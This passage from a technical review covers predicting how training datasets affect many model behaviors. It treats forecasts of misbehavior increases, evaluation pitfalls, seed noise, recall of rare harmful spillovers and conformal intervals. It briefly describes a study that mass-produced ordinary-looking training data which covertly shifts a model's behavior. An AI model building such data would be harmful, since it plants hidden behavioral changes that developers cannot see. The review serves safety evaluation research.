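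The test used the five most capable models and datasets that were not in the regression's training data. About 80 percent of the time, the forecast was higher for a case in which the misbehavior increased than for one in which it didn't. A regression on earlier runs therefore worked for new datasets and stronger models together, although its training data already included the kinds of misbehavior tested.

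The regression's probabilities are less impressive. About 22 percent of the test cases were increases, so always predicting a 22 percent chance would give an average squared error of 0.172, compared with 0.134 for the regression.

Chen and colleagues found that the regression relies almost entirely on the dataset's highest rating, which is the same for all 16 misbehaviors. Its forecasts are therefore close to an additive baseline in log-odds, with a row level estimated from the text. This solves an important part of the cold-start problem, but the regression is better at identifying dangerous datasets than at predicting which misbehavior each will cause.

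The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used their ratings to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

### Combining the predictors

Because the predictors estimate different parts of a transfer matrix, one model could use several of them:

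prediction = cⱼ + rᵢ + w · sᵢⱼ + uᵢ · vⱼ

Here cⱼ is target j's average in earlier runs, and rᵢ is source i's general level, estimated by reading the dataset. The score sᵢⱼ comes from activation distance, persona vectors or steering, and earlier runs determine its weight w. The last term contains the latent factors, which stay at zero for a new source until it has seed entries.

Suppose a target's average is −3 in log-odds, the dataset's reading adds 2, and the pair's activation score adds 1. The total is 0, which is a predicted rate of 50 percent. If seed tests after the run come out 1 log-odds unit lower than predicted on several other targets, the source's level falls by 1 and the prediction drops to 27 percent.

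A single activation score needs only one weight, whereas inductive matrix completion on whole activation vectors would have far more features than sources. None of these studies fitted such a combined model, so it isn't known how much each part would add to the others.

More training runs would make it easier to find out. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training data but change one of eight behaviors. That is far more rows than any matrix above has. However, the search kept datasets whose effects were hard to guess from the text, so they aren't typical of the data that developers use. A model fitted to them alone would predict side effects far too often. Ye and colleagues found that leading language models predicted the effects better than people did.

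## How to tell whether a prediction can be trusted

People need predictions for effects they haven't measured, so a test should hide measurements in the same pattern in which they will later be missing. A close fit to the visible entries doesn't show that a model can predict the hidden ones. Ten factors fitted to a 100-by-100 table of pure noise explain about 31 percent of its variance but predict nothing about an entry left out of the fit. The four-by-four block of misalignment rates from Askin and colleagues also gave a close fit but poor predictions.

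### Hiding whole rows and columns

Each use of a transfer matrix calls for a different test:

| Use | What to hide |
|---|---|
| Filling gaps among familiar sources and targets | Random cells |
| Predicting a new run after a few tests | A whole row except its seed entries |
| Predicting a dataset before training on it | A whole row |
| Predicting a test nobody has run yet | A whole column |
| Predicting a new dataset's effect on a new test | Rows and columns together |
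| Predicting next year's models or datasets | Every row after a cutoff date |

If the matrix contains near-identical rows, a test on randomly hidden cells is far too easy to show how well the method will work in later use. Suppose 100 rows come from 20 datasets, each used at five learning rates, and a researcher hides 10 percent of the cells at random. For all but about one in 10,000 hidden cells, the same dataset's effect on the same target is still visible at another learning rate. The test then mostly measures how well the method interpolates between learning rates. To test prediction for a new dataset, the researcher has to hide all five of its rows together.

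Subtracting column means before hiding a cell also reveals its value, because each column then sums to zero and the hidden value is exactly minus the sum of the others. When both the row and the column are supposed to be new, more data must be left out of the fit. Hiding 10 rows and 10 columns of a 100-by-100 matrix leaves 100 test cells where they cross and 8,100 cells for fitting. The other 1,800 cells must stay out of the fit because they show how strong the new sources are or how easily the new targets change.

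The number of factors, the penalty and the activation layer have to be chosen without using the test data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose their settings using validation scores held out from each training set. For their test on later models, they picked the time window based on release dates and the number of available scores, before looking at any errors.

The errors on a new row can also depend on how unusual the row is. Zhang and colleagues found that most prediction methods were less accurate on new models whose answers were less like those of earlier models. An overall error rate can hide this, so it helps to report errors separately for rows with and without a close relative in the training data.

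The number of test cells is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. A matrix with 20 held-out rows and 100,000 columns has two million test cells but only 20 new sources. If the method misjudges one source's general strength, it will be wrong about most of that row, so confidence intervals should come from resampling rows rather than cells.

### Measuring the gain over simple predictions

A method that claims to predict particular pairs should report how much it improves on the additive baseline, fitted to the same visible entries on the same scale:

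gain = 1 − (method's squared error ÷ additive baseline's squared error)

A gain of 0 means the latent factors added nothing. By this measure, Jin and Ren's factorization gained 39 percent over the baseline for MPT in domain, but only 7 percent for OLMo-7B.

Research on transferability metrics shows what can happen without such a comparison. These metrics are quick scores meant to predict which pretrained model will do best on a target, so that not every candidate has to be fine-tuned. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) used a common test with 11 image models to compare six metrics with a fixed ranking that puts the largest models first and ignores the target. On a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top models, the fixed ranking averaged 0.91 over six datasets, while the best metric averaged 0.57.

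The fixed ranking worked because one large model, ResNet-152, came first on 8 of the benchmark's 10 datasets. Singh and colleagues seem to have made the ranking after seeing this pattern, so its score of 0.91 may be slightly too high. A fairer baseline would rank the models for each target by their average results on the other targets. When the researchers removed the four largest models, every metric scored below 0.6 on all but two datasets, so much of the metrics' apparent success had also come from ranking large models highly.

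In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with targets. They created 100 targets of different sizes from each of four image datasets and ranked them by a single model's predicted performance. Ranking targets by their number of classes gave an average correlation of 0.87 with the model's actual performance, compared with 0.90 for the best metric. When every target had the same number of classes, that metric's correlation fell to 0.54.

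### Noise from the training run

Training the same model on the same data with a new random seed gives a somewhat different result. No method can predict this part of an entry, so it limits how accurate any prediction can look:

highest possible R² = variance of repeatable effects ÷ (variance of repeatable effects + variance of noise)

This ratio is also the correlation to expect between two repeats of the same measurements. Jin and Ren's repeated runs had a correlation of 0.94, but a correlation that high doesn't show that the interactions repeat well. Suppose general row and column levels account for 90 percent of the variance, interactions for 4 percent and noise for 6 percent. Two repeats would also have a correlation of 0.94. After the levels are removed, only 4 of the remaining 10 percentage points are repeatable, so even a perfect model of the interactions would explain just 40 percent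 of the variance left by the additive baseline. Averaging each test entry over five seeds would raise this limit to 77 percent.

*Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the noise can be. The researchers trained networks on recordings of people using their hands, then fine-tuned them on 20 simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer. Each model attempted every task from 144 starting positions. The researchers made 12 comparisons between training recipes, using three seeds per recipe, so each comparison measures a row of 20 effects three times.

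They then tried to predict each task's effect in one seed from its average in the other two. This should be much easier than matrix completion, because the other two seeds provide measurements of the same cell. They compared this method with two simple references, one that predicted the same average effect for every task and one that used only the task's difficulty. In all 12 comparisons, the two-seed average did worse than at least one of the references for at least one of the three seeds.

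The results were worst for a comparison between two sets of 5,000 recordings, one chosen to suit the robot tasks and the other at random. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were −0.21, −0.48 and −0.43, and the prediction had the right sign for only 8 of the 36 effects that weren't zero. Its squared error was 359 square points larger than that of the overall average. The limited number of attempts per task can account for a variance of at most about 35 square points in each effect, so most of the noise must have come from training, and more tests of the same models wouldn't have removed it.

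In other comparisons, the order of the tasks was more repeatable than the sizes of the effects. In one comparison of smaller sets, the rank correlations were 0.66, 0.56 and 0.31, but the two-seed average had a larger squared error than both references.

Part of the reason is that the average of two noisy measurements is still noisy. Let S be the variance of the repeatable differences between tasks and N the variance of the noise in one seed. The squared errors are then about

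two-seed average: 1.5 N  
same prediction for every task: S + N

The two-seed average is better only if S is more than half of N. At the break-even point, the two-seed average already has a correlation of 0.41 with the new seed. Pulling each task's average towards the overall average by the right amount would remove this disadvantage. A rank correlation can't show that a prediction needs this correction, because it ignores the sizes of the effects.

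The same study shows why a matched control is important. Models trained on the 5,000 selected recordings did 4.29 percentage points better than models trained on the full pool of 40,000, but models trained on 5,000 random recordings also did 3.69 points better. The estimated gain from the selection itself is therefore 0.60 points, with a 95 percent interval from −13.15 to 14.35, which is too wide to show whether the selection helped. If further seeds varied as much as these three, narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 30 seeds.

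Most transfer matrices have one run per source, and repeating every run 30 times would rarely be practical. Repeating a random sample of the rows a few times would at least give an estimate of the noise. Without that estimate, it's hard to tell whether a low score means that the method is poor or that the remaining variation is mostly noise.

### Rankings that depend on the test

Even a large experiment may not reliably show which method is best. Agostinelli and colleagues compared five transferability metrics in 715,000 experimental setups, varying the pool of source models, the target dataset and the measure of success. For each pair of setups that differed in only one of these, they calculated the rank correlation between the two orderings of the metrics. A correlation of 1 means the orderings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

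| What changed | Choosing a source dataset | Choosing a model architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of source models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The best metric also depended on whether it was used to choose a source dataset or an architecture. For source datasets, LogME came first in 56 percent of the setups and NLEEP in 4 percent. For architectures, NLEEP came first in 73 percent and LogME in 17 percent.

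The 715,000 setups combine the same 440 or so fine-tuned models and 26 target datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 715,000 independent tests would. For matrix completion, the most important finding is that results change between targets, because a method that does best on familiar target columns may not do best on a new one.

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, found that even the choice of examples from one target can change how source models rank. They drew five random samples of about 27 images each (5 percent) from a set of 546 breast ultrasound images. LogME ranked a model trained on images of blood cells as the best source for four of the samples and the worst for the fifth.

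The correct ranking, which the researchers found by fine-tuning the models, was unstable too. The blood-cell model came third, sixth or tenth, depending on which ultrasound images they used. A model trained on images of colon tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates the classes. The test set had only 156 images, so each accuracy had a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, and many of the models' accuracies differed by less than that.

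Rankings also don't show how much performance differs between sources. When the target was blood-cell images, every fine-tuned model had an AUROC of at least 0.99, so choosing the lowest-ranked source would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.01. Reporting the performance lost by following a prediction shows whether ranking errors matter.

### Why average error misses rare spillovers

A predictor can look accurate overall while missing every effect that matters for safety. Suppose a matrix has 10,000 entries. Of these, 9,980 are ordinary effects with a variance of 4, and the other 20 are harmful spillovers of size 10. Predictor A has a mean squared error of 0.25 on the ordinary entries but predicts 0 for all 20 spillovers. Its R² is

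1 − (9,980 × 0.25 + 20 × 100) ÷ (9,980 × 4 + 20 × 100) = 1 − 4,495 ÷ 41,920 ≈ 0.89

Predictor B is less accurate on ordinary entries, with a mean squared error of 0.5, but does equally well on the spillovers:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Median error | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Spillovers among the 200 highest predictions | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Both usual measures favor predictor A. The last row is more useful to someone who can afford to check 200 of the entries. It gives the recall of large effects at a fixed testing budget:

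recall = large effects found within the budget ÷ all large effects

Choosing the 200 entries at random would find 0.4 of the spillovers on average. The additive baseline is harder to beat, because it would choose entries from the most harmful sources and the most easily affected targets. If a latent-factor model finds no more spillovers than this baseline, it hasn't helped locate the unexpected effects.

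The budget should match how people will use the predictions. After a training run, a team might have time for 20 of 500 possible safety tests, so the relevant number is the share of that run's large effects that those 20 tests would catch. Before training, the budget might be the number of datasets someone can inspect by hand. Evaluators also have to define a large effect in advance, preferably by the amount of harm rather than the distribution of the results.

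Recall is hard to estimate because large effects are rare. A random tenth of the matrix in the example would contain two spillovers on average, and 12 percent of such samples would contain none. Even if a model found 20 out of 20 independent spillovers, this would show only that its true recall is probably above 86 percent. If the 20 came from one or two datasets, the evidence would be much weaker.

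The test also needs some rows where researchers measured every target, whether or not they expected an effect. If they measure only the cells the model flags, they won't find the spillovers it missed, and its recall will look perfect.

### Conformal prediction intervals

A single predicted number gives no warning that it may be far off. Conformal prediction adds an interval to any predictor by using its errors on measurements that it hasn't seen. Gui, Barber and Ma (2023), in *Conformalized matrix completion*, adapted it to matrices. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

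1. Set aside some of the known entries for calibration.
2. Complete the matrix using the rest.
3. Compute the size of the error on each calibration entry.
4. Choose a margin that covers slightly more than 90 percent of these errors, and add it on both sides of every new prediction.

With 99 calibration entries, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6 points, a prediction of 20 becomes an interval from 14 to 26. The method can also widen intervals where the predictor seems less certain.

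This method doesn't assume low rank, but it does need exchangeability, which means the new entry must be as likely as any calibration entry to have the largest error, the second largest, and so on. The new entry's error then has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100.

Missing entries often differ from known ones because researchers choose what to measure. Gui and colleagues correct for this by weighting each calibration error by

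(1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the chance that someone would have measured that entry. An entry with a 20 percent chance gets a weight of 4 and one with an 80 percent chance gets 0.25, because missing entries are more likely to resemble the first. On average, the intervals then cover at least 90 percent of the missing entries, minus a term for errors in the estimated chances.

The correction can't handle a new row because it assumes that every entry had some chance p of being measured, independently of the others. If nobody has trained on a dataset, p is zero for the entries in its row. As p approaches zero, the weight and the interval both grow without limit. Guessing a larger p makes the interval finite, but it may be far too narrow. Suppose errors on old rows follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a 90 percent margin of about 3.3. If the standard deviation on a new kind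 of dataset is 6, that margin will cover only 42 percent of the entries.

One remedy is to calibrate on whole rows. Researchers leave some earlier sources out of the fit, predict all their effects, and record the largest error in each source's row. If a new source is exchangeable with 19 such sources, its largest error has a 95 percent chance of being no greater than the largest error recorded for them. This bound covers every effect in the new row at once. However, 12 calibration sources can support a confidence level of at most 92 percent, and if the matrix has only 12 rows, some are needed to fit the model. The bound also isn't guaranteed for a dataset chosen because it looks unusual, since that dataset isn't exchangeable with ordinary ones.

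Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried something similar with columns, setting the width of 80 percent intervals for each of 23 benchmarks from the errors on the other 22. The typical interval was 32 points wide when they revealed 5 of the benchmark's scores and 23 points wide when they revealed 20. The intervals contained almost exactly 80 percent of the hidden scores overall. This result was nearly certain in advance because every benchmark helped set the intervals for the others, and it doesn't show that the intervals reached 80 percent coverage on each benchmark.

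Intervals with high average coverage can also miss the entries that matter most. In the example with 20 spillovers, they could cover 99.8 percent of the matrix and miss all 20. Coverage for single entries is also not enough for a safety check on many targets, because in a row of 500 separate 90 percent intervals, about 50 would miss. *Structured Conformal Inference for Matrix Completion with Applications to Group Recommender Systems* (2024) extends the method to groups of entries, but it still relies on assumptions about how the groups were sampled.

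### Guarantees that assume low rank

Another way to get an interval is to assume that the low-rank model is true. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) do this for benchmark scores in *Certifiable Evaluation*. They treat the score table as a rank-r matrix plus noise that rarely takes extreme values. The row scores are the models' capabilities, and the column scores are the tasks' requirements. They prove that testing a model on fewer than r tasks can't give any useful guarantee about its score on an unseen task, because at least one of the model's capabilities would still be unknown.

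They also derive an interval for unseen tasks. For a given number of tests and factors, its width is proportional to

size of the noise ÷ smallest singular value of the tested tasks' requirements

The smallest singular value measures how well the tests separate the factors. Suppose the factors are medicine and law. If one test needs only medicine and another needs only law, their requirements are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the smallest singular value is 1. If both tests need medicine and the second also needs a little law, the requirements are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The smallest singular value is then 0.07, and the interval is about 14 times as wide.

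Karuturi and colleagues use this to choose which tasks to run. They found an effective rank of 8 in the scores of 157 language models on 86 tasks. The tasks they chose gave intervals half as wide as randomly chosen tasks did, and coverage was within 0.8 percentage points of the intended 95 percent.

The main difficulty is the assumption that a transfer matrix has rank r. An isolated spillover isn't a combination of the r factors, so the model can fit it only as noise. The interval could be narrow and still exclude the true value. The result is also an "oracle" bound, which usually means it assumes the tasks' factor scores are known. For a new target, those scores would have to be estimated from earlier measurements or side information, and errors in them would widen the interval.

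In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study the more general question of when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They show that when a model has to work in several environments, the number of samples needed depends on how much the environments differ. Any such guarantee requires defining the family first, which is especially hard when the concern is a behavior nobody has thought to test.
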